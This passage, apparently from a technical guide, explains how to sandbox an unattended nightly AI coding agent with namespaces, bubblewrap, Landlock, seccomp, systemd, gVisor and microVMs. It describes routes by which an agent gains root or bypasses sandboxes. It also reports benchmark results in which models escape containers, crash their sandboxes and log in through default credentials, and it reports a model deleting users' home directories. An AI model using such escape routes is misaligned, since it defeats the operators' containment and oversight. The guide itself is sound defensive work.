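An ordinary user can create a user namespace but can map only one ID, their own. For user 1500, the map is `0 1500 1`. Mapping a larger range requires a privilege outside the namespace, so container tools that work without root, such as Podman, use a small privileged helper. The helper has to gain a capability when it starts, and the `no_new_privs` flag and an empty bounding set each prevent that. A tool that needs a range therefore won't start from the service file above. To run such a tool, the operator has to leave the `NoNewPrivileges=`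 and `CapabilityBoundingSet=` lines out of the service file and have the tool set `no_new_privs` for the processes inside the container, where the agent runs.

### Harnesses that refuse root

A few products check for root themselves. Claude Code refuses to start as root in its most permissive mode, and this also applies when someone launches it with `sudo`, according to Arantic Docs, a third-party guide. The check can unexpectedly block Claude Code in a container, because a process running as root there has user ID 0 inside the container even if its ID on the host is 100000. Anthropic recommends running the container or virtual machine as a non-root user, which avoids the problem and is safer.

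The refusal is specific to that mode, so it doesn't protect a job that runs as root with ordinary permission rules. The team can add a check that works with any harness by putting this at the top of the job's script:

```
[ "$(id -u)" -ne 0 ] || exit 1
```

The script then stops if its effective user ID is 0. A failed run at 02:00 is annoying, but much better than finding out months later that a cron line was in the wrong crontab.

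### What user namespaces expose

User namespaces let a user build a sandbox without root. Bubblewrap, the program that Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses on Linux, can use a user namespace to give a process its own view of the filesystem. The alternative is usually a service or helper that runs as root and sets up the sandbox for the user, and a mistake in that program could give the user root.

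User namespaces also expose more of the kernel to ordinary users. Since Linux 3.8, a process has been able to create a user namespace without privileges, and it then holds every capability inside that namespace. It can call code for mounting filesystems and configuring networks that previously only root could call. If that code has a flaw, an ordinary process may be able to exploit it to become root on the host. An empty bounding set and the `no_new_privs` flag don't prevent this, because the process gets its new capabilities by creating a namespace, not by starting a privileged program.

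The rules for user namespaces have also had flaws. The manual describes one in which a process with user ID 0 that lacked the capability to attach capabilities to files could bypass that restriction by creating a namespace that mapped user ID 0 inside to user ID 0 outside. Linux 5.12 fixed this by requiring that capability for such a mapping.

Some administrators turn off unprivileged user namespaces altogether, and Ubuntu has restricted them by default since version 24.04. That's sensible on a server where nothing else needs them. But if this leads the operator to run the agent without a sandbox, or to start the sandbox as root, the server has probably become less safe.

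The best arrangement for the nightly job is to build the sandbox with one user namespace and then stop the agent from creating more inside it. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option or a system-call filter can block the additional namespaces. This would affect the job's tests only if they start containers or sandboxes of their own.

### Installing packages without root

Updating dependencies rarely requires root, because most languages have package managers that can install packages into a project's own directory. In Python, the agent creates a virtual environment, a private directory of packages, inside the workspace and installs everything there. JavaScript's `npm` installs packages in the project's `node_modules` directory by default. Many package managers also keep a cache in the user's home directory, so the operator should make that cache writable or move it into the workspace.

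Trouble usually starts when an installation fails with a permission error and the agent, or a person fixing the job, adds `sudo`. Any install scripts in the package then run as root. The error normally means the package manager is trying to write to a system directory, and the fix is to have it install into the workspace instead.

System packages, such as a database client or a C library, are harder to install without root. It's best to install them before the job runs, either on the server or in the container image. If an update needs a new library, it's safer to let that night's run fail than to give an unattended agent a way to change the operating system.

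If the job must install system packages while running, it can do so as root inside a container with a user namespace. The installed files then belong to ordinary user IDs on the host. The namespace often needs to map more than one ID, because system packages may create their own accounts and some package managers switch to a separate account for downloads. The kernel rejects a switch to any ID that isn't mapped.

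A malicious package can still do damage, because an installation script that runs as `deps-agent` can read and change everything that `deps-agent` can. The `npm` option `--ignore-scripts` skips these scripts, but some packages don't work without them.

### How root comes back

An account can start out without root and gain an easy route to it later, usually because someone wanted to fix an unrelated problem.

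Passwordless `sudo` is the most obvious way for the job to gain root. Many cloud server images allow it for the default account, so an agent running under that account can become root. The `no_new_privs` flag blocks `sudo` within the job, but the team should also remove the permission in case someone later starts the agent by hand without the flag. Limiting the permission to a single command often doesn't help. For example, an account that can run only the package manager as root can still install a package whose scripts do anything as root.

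Membership of the `docker` group is less obvious and just as powerful. Docker's main service normally runs as root, and group members can tell it to start containers with access to any part of the host's disk. Developers add accounts to the group so that tests can start a database in a container. The flag doesn't help here, because the agent is sending a request to a privileged program that is already running, not starting a new one. The fix is to remove the account from the group and either use a container tool that runs without root or start the database separately before the agent runs.

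The agent can also gain root privileges by editing a script that root runs. Suppose root runs a backup every morning at 04:00, and the backup calls a script in the project's directory. If the agent can edit that script, it can add commands that will run as root during the next backup. Making the script read-only isn't enough, because anyone who can write to the directory can replace the file. Root should only run scripts that root owns, in directories that no other account can change.

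Sharing an account between jobs is a less obvious problem. The kernel generally lets processes with the same user ID stop one another and read each other's files, and on many systems they can also inspect each other's memory. If the nightly job shares its account with a deployment job that may use `sudo`, the agent could alter the deployment job's files and wait for that job to run. According to the kernel documentation, the `no_new_privs` flag protects an account from this kind of escalation only if every process running under that account has it.

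The nightly job should have an unprivileged account that nobody can log in to and no other service uses, as OpenSSH's instructions describe for its own account. The team should recheck the account's groups and `sudo` permissions whenever someone changes the server to get a failing test to pass.

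## Restricting files and system calls

Even under its separate account, the nightly job can read every file on the server that is readable by all users, and it can make nearly any of the kernel's several hundred system calls. A user can restrict both without root, using namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. Child processes inherit these limits, just as they inherit the user ID.

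### Building a small filesystem with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, gives a process a filesystem containing only the directories that the operator lists. It uses a mount namespace, which is a private view of which directories appear where. As Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page explains, the view starts completely empty, with a root directory that exists only in memory. Bubblewrap then adds directories in the order of its options. For the nightly job, the command could be:

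```
bwrap --unshare-user --disable-userns --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc /etc \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/deps-agent /srv/deps-agent \
  --bind /srv/deps-agent/work /srv/deps-agent/work \
  --ro-bind /srv/deps-agent/work/.git /srv/deps-agent/work/.git \
  --bind /var/log/deps-agent /var/log/deps-agent \
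  --chdir /srv/deps-agent/work --new-session --die-with-parent \
  /srv/deps-agent/run-job
```

Bubblewrap carries this out in the following steps:

1. It creates a user namespace, which an ordinary user needs in order to rearrange directories, along with the mount and process namespaces.
2. It adds the system's programs and settings (`/usr` and `/etc`) as read-only.
3. It adds an empty `/tmp`, a few basic devices and a fresh `/proc`, the directory in which Linux lists running processes.
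4. It adds the job's own directory as read-only, makes the workspace inside it writable, and then makes the repository's `.git` directory read-only again. If the last two options were the other way round, the writable workspace would cover the read-only `.git`.
5. It gives up its capabilities, sets `no_new_privs` and starts the job's script, which starts the harness.

The command assumes that a fixed script has already cloned the repository, since cloning needs no judgement from a model. The agent can't commit because `.git` is read-only, but the separate publishing program makes the commit.

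The command doesn't mention `/home`, so home directories don't exist inside the sandbox. A process that tries to open a colleague's login key gets a "no such file" error. This also protects against mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this mostly happened when Codex ran with full access and no sandbox (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. In the nightly job's sandbox, the same error could destroy the workspace and the logs, but not anyone's home directory.

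The process namespace (`--unshare-pid`) gives the job its own set of process IDs, which covers only its own processes. The job then can't stop or inspect any other process on the server, even one with the same user ID. The job also needs the fresh `/proc`, because the host's `/proc` would still list every process on the server.

`--new-session` disconnects the job from any terminal. Without it, a sandboxed program may be able to insert keystrokes into the terminal that started it, and the shell outside the sandbox would run them. The job has no terminal when it runs at 02:00, but it will have one when somebody eventually runs the script by hand to debug it.

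Bubblewrap doesn't restrict system calls unless the operator supplies a filter, and this command leaves the network open because network access needs separate rules. Bubblewrap also can't revoke access to a file that the launcher opened earlier and passed on. Its developers call it a toolkit for building sandboxes, with no security policy of its own. It therefore accepts `--bind / /`, which gives the sandbox the whole disk.

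### Landlock

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without creating a namespace, so it also works on servers where the administrator has turned off user namespaces. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's manual for the feature, describes how a program uses it:

1. The program lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading files, deleting them or connecting to a TCP port. Landlock will forbid these everywhere unless a rule allows them.
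2. It adds rules. Each one grants some of those actions for one directory and everything beneath it, or for one port.
3. It sets `no_new_privs`.
4. It applies the rules to itself. It can add further sets of rules later, up to 16 in all, but it can never remove one.

When several rule sets are in force, a process can use a file only if every set allows it. Within a set, one rule anywhere along the file's path is enough to allow access, and rules can only grant access, not remove it. If one rule makes the workspace writable, no other rule in the set can make the `.git` directory inside it read-only. To keep `.git` read-only, the operator would have to grant write access to each of the other subdirectories separately, and then the agent couldn't create a new file at the top level of the workspace.

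This may be one reason Codex changed its method. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access on Linux in November 2025. Codex now uses bubblewrap by default and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

Like ordinary file permissions, Landlock mostly checks a file when a process opens it, so files opened before the rules took effect stay usable. It can't restrict pipes or sockets that a process reaches through `/proc`, although a related rule limits which other processes that process can inspect. Its network rules specify only ports, so allowing connections to port 443 permits them to any server on that port.

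The kernel's version matters more for Landlock than for bubblewrap. Version 4 of Landlock's interface added restrictions on TCP ports, version 6 on signals and one kind of local socket, version 9 on sockets that appear as files, and version 10 on UDP. Salaün encourages programs to check the interface version and drop any restrictions the kernel doesn't support. That is sensible for a desktop application, since partial protection is better than none, but a background job's sandbox could then block a socket on one server and allow it on another without anyone there to notice. The job should check the version and refuse to start if it's too low.

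### Seccomp filters

Bubblewrap and Landlock control which files a process can use, but the process can still make most system calls. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs on every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, along with the processor type. It can allow the call, return an error, kill the process or pass the decision to a supervising program. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can add filters but not remove them.

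The nightly job never needs to mount a disk, load a kernel module or change the clock, so a system call filter can block these requests before the relevant kernel code runs. Ordinary permissions already block most of them, but only after they reach that code, and a flaw in it could give an attacker root.

A filter can check only the numeric values of a system call's arguments. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read that memory. The filter can therefore block all file opening but can't allow one directory and forbid another. When a program creates a socket, one argument is a number for the socket's type, so a filter can refuse all Unix sockets (the kind that connects programs on the same machine). But the program passes the memory address of the socket's destination in a later call, so the filter can't block only connections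 to the socket that controls Docker.

Another gap is io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program submit operations through a queue it shares with the kernel. The kernel doesn't run the filter on queued operations, so a filter that blocks socket calls should also block the call that sets up io_uring.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. A program called `sandbox-exec` reads a profile, applies it to itself and then starts the command, and the kernel checks the profile each time the command or its children try something. A profile can cover files, network connections, signals and requests to other macOS services. A very simple one looks like this:

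```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/private/tmp/deps-work"))
```

Seatbelt applies the last matching rule, so this profile forbids writing anywhere except one directory. The profile has to give that directory's real path. Anthropic notes that `/tmp` on macOS is a link to `/private/tmp` and that Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule for `/tmp/deps-work` would have no effect.

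Unlike Landlock, Seatbelt can make exceptions inside a writable directory, even for files that don't exist yet. But if the profile lets a command start a program through another service, the program runs as that service's child and doesn't inherit the profile. Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` long ago, but Codex still relies on it.

### The file and system-call lines of the service file

Systemd can set up most of the same limits for the nightly job without a `bwrap` command. These lines go under `[Service]`, next to the three identity lines:

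```
ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
PrivateTmp=yes
TemporaryFileSystem=/srv:ro
BindReadOnlyPaths=/srv/deps-agent
BindPaths=/srv/deps-agent/work
ReadOnlyPaths=/srv/deps-agent/work/.git
LogsDirectory=deps-agent
InaccessiblePaths=-/run/docker.sock -/run/dbus
SystemCallFilter=@system-service
SystemCallFilter=~io_uring_setup
SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM
SystemCallArchitectures=native
```

- `ProtectSystem=strict` makes the whole filesystem read-only apart from `/dev`, `/proc` and `/sys`. The weaker value `yes` covers only `/usr` and the boot files, and `full` adds `/etc`.
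- `ProtectHome=yes` makes `/home`, `/root` and `/run/user` look empty. The last of these holds sockets that belong to logged-in users.
- `PrivateTmp=yes` gives the job its own temporary directories, which systemd deletes when the job stops.
- The next three lines hide everything in `/srv`, where this team keeps its other projects, then put back the job's own directory as read-only and its workspace as writable.
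- `ReadOnlyPaths=` protects the repository's git hooks and settings. If the clone is missing, the service doesn't start.
- `LogsDirectory=` creates a writable directory for the harness's logs.
- `InaccessiblePaths=` hides the sockets of Docker and of D-Bus, a message service that Linux programs use to make requests of one another. The minus signs tell systemd to carry on if a path doesn't exist.
- `SystemCallFilter=@system-service` allows a set of calls that ordinary services use and refuses the rest. The second filter line removes io_uring from that set.
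- `SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM` makes a refused call return a "not permitted" error. Without it, systemd kills the process, and the morning log shows a crash with no obvious cause.
- `SystemCallArchitectures=native` blocks calls in the formats of other processor types, such as 32-bit calls on a 64-bit machine.

Bubblewrap starts with an empty filesystem and adds directories, while systemd starts with the server's whole filesystem and removes access to parts of it. With the systemd lines above, the job can still read world-readable files in `/var` and `/opt`. If either directory holds anything private, it needs the same restriction as `/srv`.

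The system-call filter's `@system-service` set leaves out the mount calls that bubblewrap needs, so every command that a harness runs through bubblewrap inside this service will fail. The team can add `@mount` to the filter and have two layers, or turn off the harness's own sandbox and rely on the service. If the team uses only one layer, it should be the service, because that also confines the harness itself.

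### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Both harnesses can build a sandbox themselves, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The table draws on Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's *Permissions* and *Agent approvals & security*. The Codex column describes `workspace-write` mode, which the nightly job would need to edit files.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
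| On without any setup | No | Yes |
| Files commands can read | Nearly the whole machine, including login keys in `~/.ssh` | The whole machine, unless a custom profile limits it |
| Files commands can write | The working directory | The workspace and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Network | No addresses allowed until someone approves them | Off |
| Seccomp filter on Linux | Optional, blocks Unix sockets | Part of the default sandbox |
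| Covered | Shell commands and their children | Shell commands, their children and built-in file operations |
| Not covered | Built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and desktop control |

Claude Code's narrower coverage is a weakness for a background job. The sandbox applies when the agent reads a file through the shell, but only Claude Code's permission rules apply when it uses the harness's built-in Read tool. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs, and recommends putting the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate tool that applies the same bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits to any program. The systemd lines also cover the whole process.

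Sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit the harness's environment variables, including any keys in them. The `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, but tokens for other services need separate handling.

Claude Code is also designed to let the agent bypass its sandbox. When the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent may retry it with a parameter that turns the sandbox off for that command. The retry goes through the normal permission check, so an unattended run refuses it by default, but a mode that approves everything would let it through. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore the parameter.

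On Linux, the sandbox runtime automatically protects files such as git hooks, but it builds its list of protected paths once, at launch. Anthropic says the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones afterwards. On macOS, Seatbelt checks at the moment of writing, so the protection extends to new repositories. Codex has a similar limit on Linux. OpenAI says it looks up the files matching a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts, so a matching file that appears later probably stays readable. Cloning the repository before the harness starts avoids both problems for files already in the repository.

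Older versions of Codex may have allowed more access than their settings suggested. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), an unofficial guide, reports that before version 0.150.0 the Linux sandbox allowed access to paths it couldn't evaluate, such as some network drives. This is weak evidence because the guide's source is another blog.

### Fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This is the best-known figure about these sandboxes, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people or tasks it covers, how prompts were counted, or how much access the sandboxes allowed.

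The figure measures how often people were interrupted. It doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, whether the remaining 16% of prompts were the risky ones, or whether people read those prompts more carefully. It also doesn't test Anthropic's plausible argument that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention.

When nobody is there to answer permission prompts, any prompt the sandbox doesn't remove becomes a refusal. If a supervised run produces 50 prompts and the sandbox removes 84% of them, 8 actions would still fail in an unattended run, and one of them might be essential.

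The 2025 announcement also claims that a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but Anthropic's current documentation says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". The documentation is right, because an injected agent can still write harmful code into the workspace, and its commands can read most of the disk by default.

### Sandlock

Claude Code and Codex mostly fix their rules before a command starts. Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for Linux, can also allow or refuse calls while the command is running. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a design that needs no root, container image, or namespace. It uses Landlock for rules set in advance, such as which directories are writable, and a seccomp filter for calls it always refuses. When the decision depends on the details of a request, such as which server a program is trying to contact, the filter pauses the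 call and passes it to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox.

A supervisor like this is easy to get wrong. If it reads a connection's destination from the process's memory, approves it and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and another thread in the same process may have changed the destination in between. Sandlock avoids this by copying the destination once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. Before it inspects the arguments of a new program, it freezes every process that could change them, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them all.

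The nightly job needs the network to download packages but may not need it to run the tests. The supervisor can detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access then. Wang and Zheng warn that program names are only a signal for tightening the rules, because hostile code can rename itself. Sandlock can also hold back all file changes until the run ends, then apply or discard them together.

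On a laptop-class machine, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start-up time of a trivial program, in the median of 20 runs. Docker's total time was about 44 times Sandlock's. For a harness that sandboxes each command separately, Sandlock would add about 2.5 seconds over 500 commands, while starting a new Docker container for each one would take over two minutes. A job that runs inside one container all night starts the container only once, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose between them for that job.

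Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, an in-memory database, and sent it 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. The table shows medians of five runs.

| | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the normal variation between runs, but the Redis test favors Sandlock. It opens its connections once and then mostly reads and writes over them, so Sandlock's supervisor had little to do under the default rules. In another test, the supervisor handled every message and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still trivial compared with a model call that takes seconds. Installing packages and running tests, which open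 thousands of small files, would better test the features that intercept file access, but Wang and Zheng don't report timings for those tasks.

The evidence on security is weaker. Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, but these were simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file or exceeding a process limit, and none involved an attacker trying to get around the rules. Sandlock doesn't run on Linux versions older than 6.12, and it doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

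### Reads left open

The most common gap is that both harnesses, by default, limit writing much more strictly than reading. They allow broad read access because a build needs compilers, libraries and settings from all over the disk. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that on Linux, Codex turns `workspace-write` into a `bwrap` command that mounts the whole disk read-only, then makes the current directory writable. The agent can therefore read anything its account can read.

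In Claude Code, the `denyRead` setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading a path, but it doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool. A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings is better. Anthropic says Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration, so one rule covers both the Read tool and sandboxed commands.

In Codex, a permission profile can refuse all reads outside the workspace except for a minimal set of system files:

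```
default_permissions = "nightly"

[permissions.nightly]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.nightly.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

Codex ignores this profile if the command line includes `--sandbox` or if any configuration file it loads sets `sandbox_mode`. It then uses the older settings, which leave the whole disk readable. Adding this profile to an existing job therefore has no effect if the script still passes `--sandbox workspace-write`.

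### Sockets to services outside

A sandbox doesn't confine services that were already running on the server, such as the Docker service, which can give an agent root. D-Bus is another risk because a process that can reach a D-Bus socket can use it to run commands through systemd, according to a copy of bubblewrap's documentation hosted by Foleosoft.

Mounting such a socket read-only stops a process from replacing or deleting the socket file, but the process can still connect and send requests. Operators sometimes overlook this and assume the read-only mount is safe. The socket has to be absent from the sandbox, or a filter has to block it. On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets only if its optional seccomp filter is present, so the team should check that the filter is there before relying on it.

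### Rules widened until the build passes

Sandboxes tend to weaken as people add access to fix failed builds. On many Linux systems, for example, `/etc/resolv.conf`, the file that tells programs how to look up internet addresses, is a link to a file in `/run`. The `bwrap` command for the nightly job includes `/etc` but not `/run`, so on these systems the link is broken inside the sandbox and every download fails. Adding all of `/run` solves the problem but also exposes the Docker and D-Bus sockets, so the right fix is to add only the file that the link points to.

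Some exceptions to a sandbox's restrictions are more harmful than they appear. Anthropic and NVIDIA's team both warn against allowing writes to shell start-up files, and Anthropic also warns against allowing writes to directories that hold programs. To troubleshoot Docker, Anthropic suggests adding `docker *` to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. That may suit a developer who approves each command, but it effectively gives an unattended agent control of the host.

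Exceptions also accumulate across settings files, because Claude Code combines the path lists from every file it loads, including the project's own. An exception that one developer adds to the repository's settings to fix a local build can also widen the sandbox for the nightly job.

When a run fails, the team should find the path or system call that the sandbox blocked before changing any rule. On macOS, Codex's `sandbox` command has a `--log-denials` option for this, and on Linux, `strace` lists a program's system calls and the errors they return. The team can then allow that one item and record the reason in a file that the agent can't edit.

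## Choosing a container, a user-space kernel or a virtual machine

With bubblewrap or systemd alone, the server's kernel still handles every system call the nightly job makes. A filter blocks some calls, but a malicious package could still become root on the server by exploiting a flaw in one of the remaining calls. Containers have the same weakness. gVisor and virtual machines reduce it by putting a second kernel between the job and the server's kernel. They use more computing resources, and they add little protection if the operator also gives the job direct access to the server's files.

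### Where the boundary lies

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes restricted by namespaces and filters. A program called a container runtime, usually runc, sets these up and starts the job. When the test runner opens a file, the host's kernel handles the request, as it would for any other program. An attacker therefore needs only one usable flaw in the host's kernel or the runtime to escape.

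gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a user-space kernel called the Sentry. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process but does much of a kernel's work, such as managing memory, processes and network connections. When the test runner makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers. If the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a system call of its own, from a short list. An attacker has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that this short list can still reach. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors found in the Linux kernel, which is mostly in C.

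A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. A microVM is a small VM with very few virtual devices. One example is Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services. It relies on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and on a monitor, a host process that provides the guest's virtual disk and network card. The guest kernel handles the test runner's system calls, and only operations on the virtual devices reach the host. To escape, an attacker usually has to become root in the guest and then exploit a flaw in the monitor or in KVM. Firecracker's monitor has a strict system-call filter that still confines an attacker who takes it over.

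Kata Containers runs each container, or group of related containers, in its own small VM, using Firecracker or another virtual machine monitor. The operator can still use the usual container images and commands, but an attacker has to break out of a VM to reach the host.

### Five products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products, each with its default settings, on one Linux server. It assumed an operator who trusts the server but not the code that an agent runs on it, which fits the nightly job. In one test, each sandbox started Python and loaded two large data libraries 100 times while the researchers recorded which kinds of system call reached the host. They also checked whether a program in the sandbox could reach each of 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited before, such as io_uring.

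| Product and engine | Type | Kinds of host system call in the test | Kinds the filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 12 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | No filter | 11 |

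The container's 62 system calls are only the ones Python needed. Hostile code in that container could try any call, because Daytona's default setup lacks the filter that Docker normally applies.

Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11 in the last column, but in a microVM like Microsandbox most of these features belong to the guest kernel, so a successful attack takes over the guest. In Daytona they belong to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also stress that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, since that depends on the kernel's version.

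A microVM still needs updates. E2B's self-hosted version was using a Firecracker release that its developers had selected 399 days earlier, and the delay across the five products ranged from zero to at least 471 days. A lack of published security flaws also doesn't necessarily mean that a microVM is secure. libkrun has none, but its developers don't run automated bug-hunting tests (fuzzing) on it and no academic team has studied it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking on that measure.

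### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

Firecracker boots in 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, according to figures Docker quotes on its blog. The 5 MB is the monitor's overhead and excludes the memory that the guest's kernel and programs use. Docker's own microVM product uses a different monitor, and its boot time and memory overhead differ.

The nightly job starts its sandbox only once, so slowdown during the run matters more than start-up time, especially with gVisor. Calculations run at nearly full speed because the processor executes them directly, but each system call takes longer because the Sentry handles it. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, starting Python and loading the libraries a single time led to about 13,000 host system calls under gVisor. Installing packages is one of the worst cases because it opens thousands of small files. The effect varies so much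 between workloads that the team should time its own job. A 20-minute run that takes 30 minutes under gVisor still fits the limit, but if it takes 50, the team needs a microVM or a longer limit.

VMs also have practical drawbacks. Many rented cloud servers are already VMs and don't allow other VMs inside them, whereas gVisor can run there. Somebody also has to maintain the guest's kernel and disk image. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that a VM hides the agent from security software on the host, so companies that monitor their computers with such software saw only an opaque VM process. Anthropic's current remedy is to let them collect event logs afterwards.

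### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), measures whether models can escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. In each task, the model has a command line inside a container with a planted weakness. The container runs inside a VM, so a model that escapes the container is still isolated from the researchers' own machines. To succeed, the model must submit a secret string stored in a file on the VM's disk.

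The model is told to escape but not what the weakness is. Four tasks concern orchestration (the software that manages containers across many machines), eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other experts' independent ratings mostly agreed to within one point.

In the original study, each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The strongest models did well on levels 1 and 2. On level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved any task on levels 4 or 5.

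Across all levels, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before its tokens ran out, often because it had no proof of authorisation. Its score therefore partly reflects refusals, which makes it a weaker measure of ability.

The paper also gives 56% for Opus 4.5, in a section added later. The 49% is the better figure because it has a confidence interval and counts attempts, as the other models' scores do. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the 56%. Solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once would give that percentage, so it may count tasks instead of attempts.

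Success rose steadily as models used more tokens, and many attempts cost about $1. At that price, the nightly job's $5 spending limit would cover about five attempts.

For the 2026 update, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of theirs. The token budget was 40 times the original, which probably explains part of the improvement.

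Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts, usually early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues counted 75 failed attempts with such crashes across the newer models, and in 18 of them the whole VM stopped responding. If the nightly job ran in a plain container on the team's server, a crash like that would take down the server. The team should treat a crashed sandbox as a possible escape attempt and investigate it before the next run.

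The results don't measure how likely a real job is to escape. Every task contains a known weakness, which a well-maintained server may not have. Nobody monitors the container or tries to stop the model, and the model has root inside the container in most tasks. It is also told to escape, whereas the nightly agent would need an injected instruction or an obstacle to work around. The results could also understate the risk, because the benchmark doesn't test whether models can find new flaws and the agents have no web search. The benchmark doesn't cover escapes from VMs, so it can't show how much safer a microVM would be.

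### Configuration, patches and a separate kernel

Eight of the 18 tasks, including all six on levels 1 and 2, involve only a configuration mistake and no software flaw. The other ten, including all five on levels 4 and 5, rely on published software flaws. An operator can therefore prevent the escapes that models found easiest just by correcting the configuration.

| Cause | Examples in the benchmark | Fix |
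|---|---|---|
| Configuration mistake | Privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket, write access to the host's `/etc`, unnecessary capabilities | Remove the setting |
| Known flaw in the runtime | Two flaws in runc, from 2019 and 2024 | Update the runtime |
| Known flaw in the kernel | Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, which let ordinary users change read-only files | Update the kernel and restart the server |
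| Flaw that nobody has fixed yet | None, since the benchmark uses only known flaws | Give the job a separate kernel |

Privileged mode turns off most of a container's protection by granting it every capability and access to the host's devices, including its disks. Operators often turn it on because their tests need to start containers. Giving the container the host's Docker socket also lets the tests do this, but it is as dangerous as putting the job's account in the `docker` group. A writable host folder can be harmless if it holds only the workspace, but write access to the host's `/etc` lets the agent change files that control programs running as root.

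If the nightly job runs in a container, it needs none of these settings. With Podman, the command could be:

```
podman run --rm --userns=keep-id --cap-drop=all \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges --read-only \
  --volume /srv/deps-agent/work:/work \
  --volume /srv/deps-agent/work/.git:/work/.git:ro \
  --volume /var/log/deps-agent:/var/log/deps-agent \
  --workdir /work localhost/deps-agent /usr/local/bin/run-job
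```

`--userns=keep-id` gives the job the same ordinary user ID inside the container as outside. `--cap-drop=all` removes its capabilities, and `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's system files, although Podman still provides a writable, temporary `/tmp`. The job can write to the workspace and the logs, but not to `.git`. The command does not block network access.

A container can also reach its host over the network. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found that models were logging in to the surrounding VM with its default credentials instead of using the planted weakness. The researchers turned off password logins and replaced the default key. The team should check which of its server's own services the container can reach, because an agent could bypass the sandbox through a login service with a weak password.

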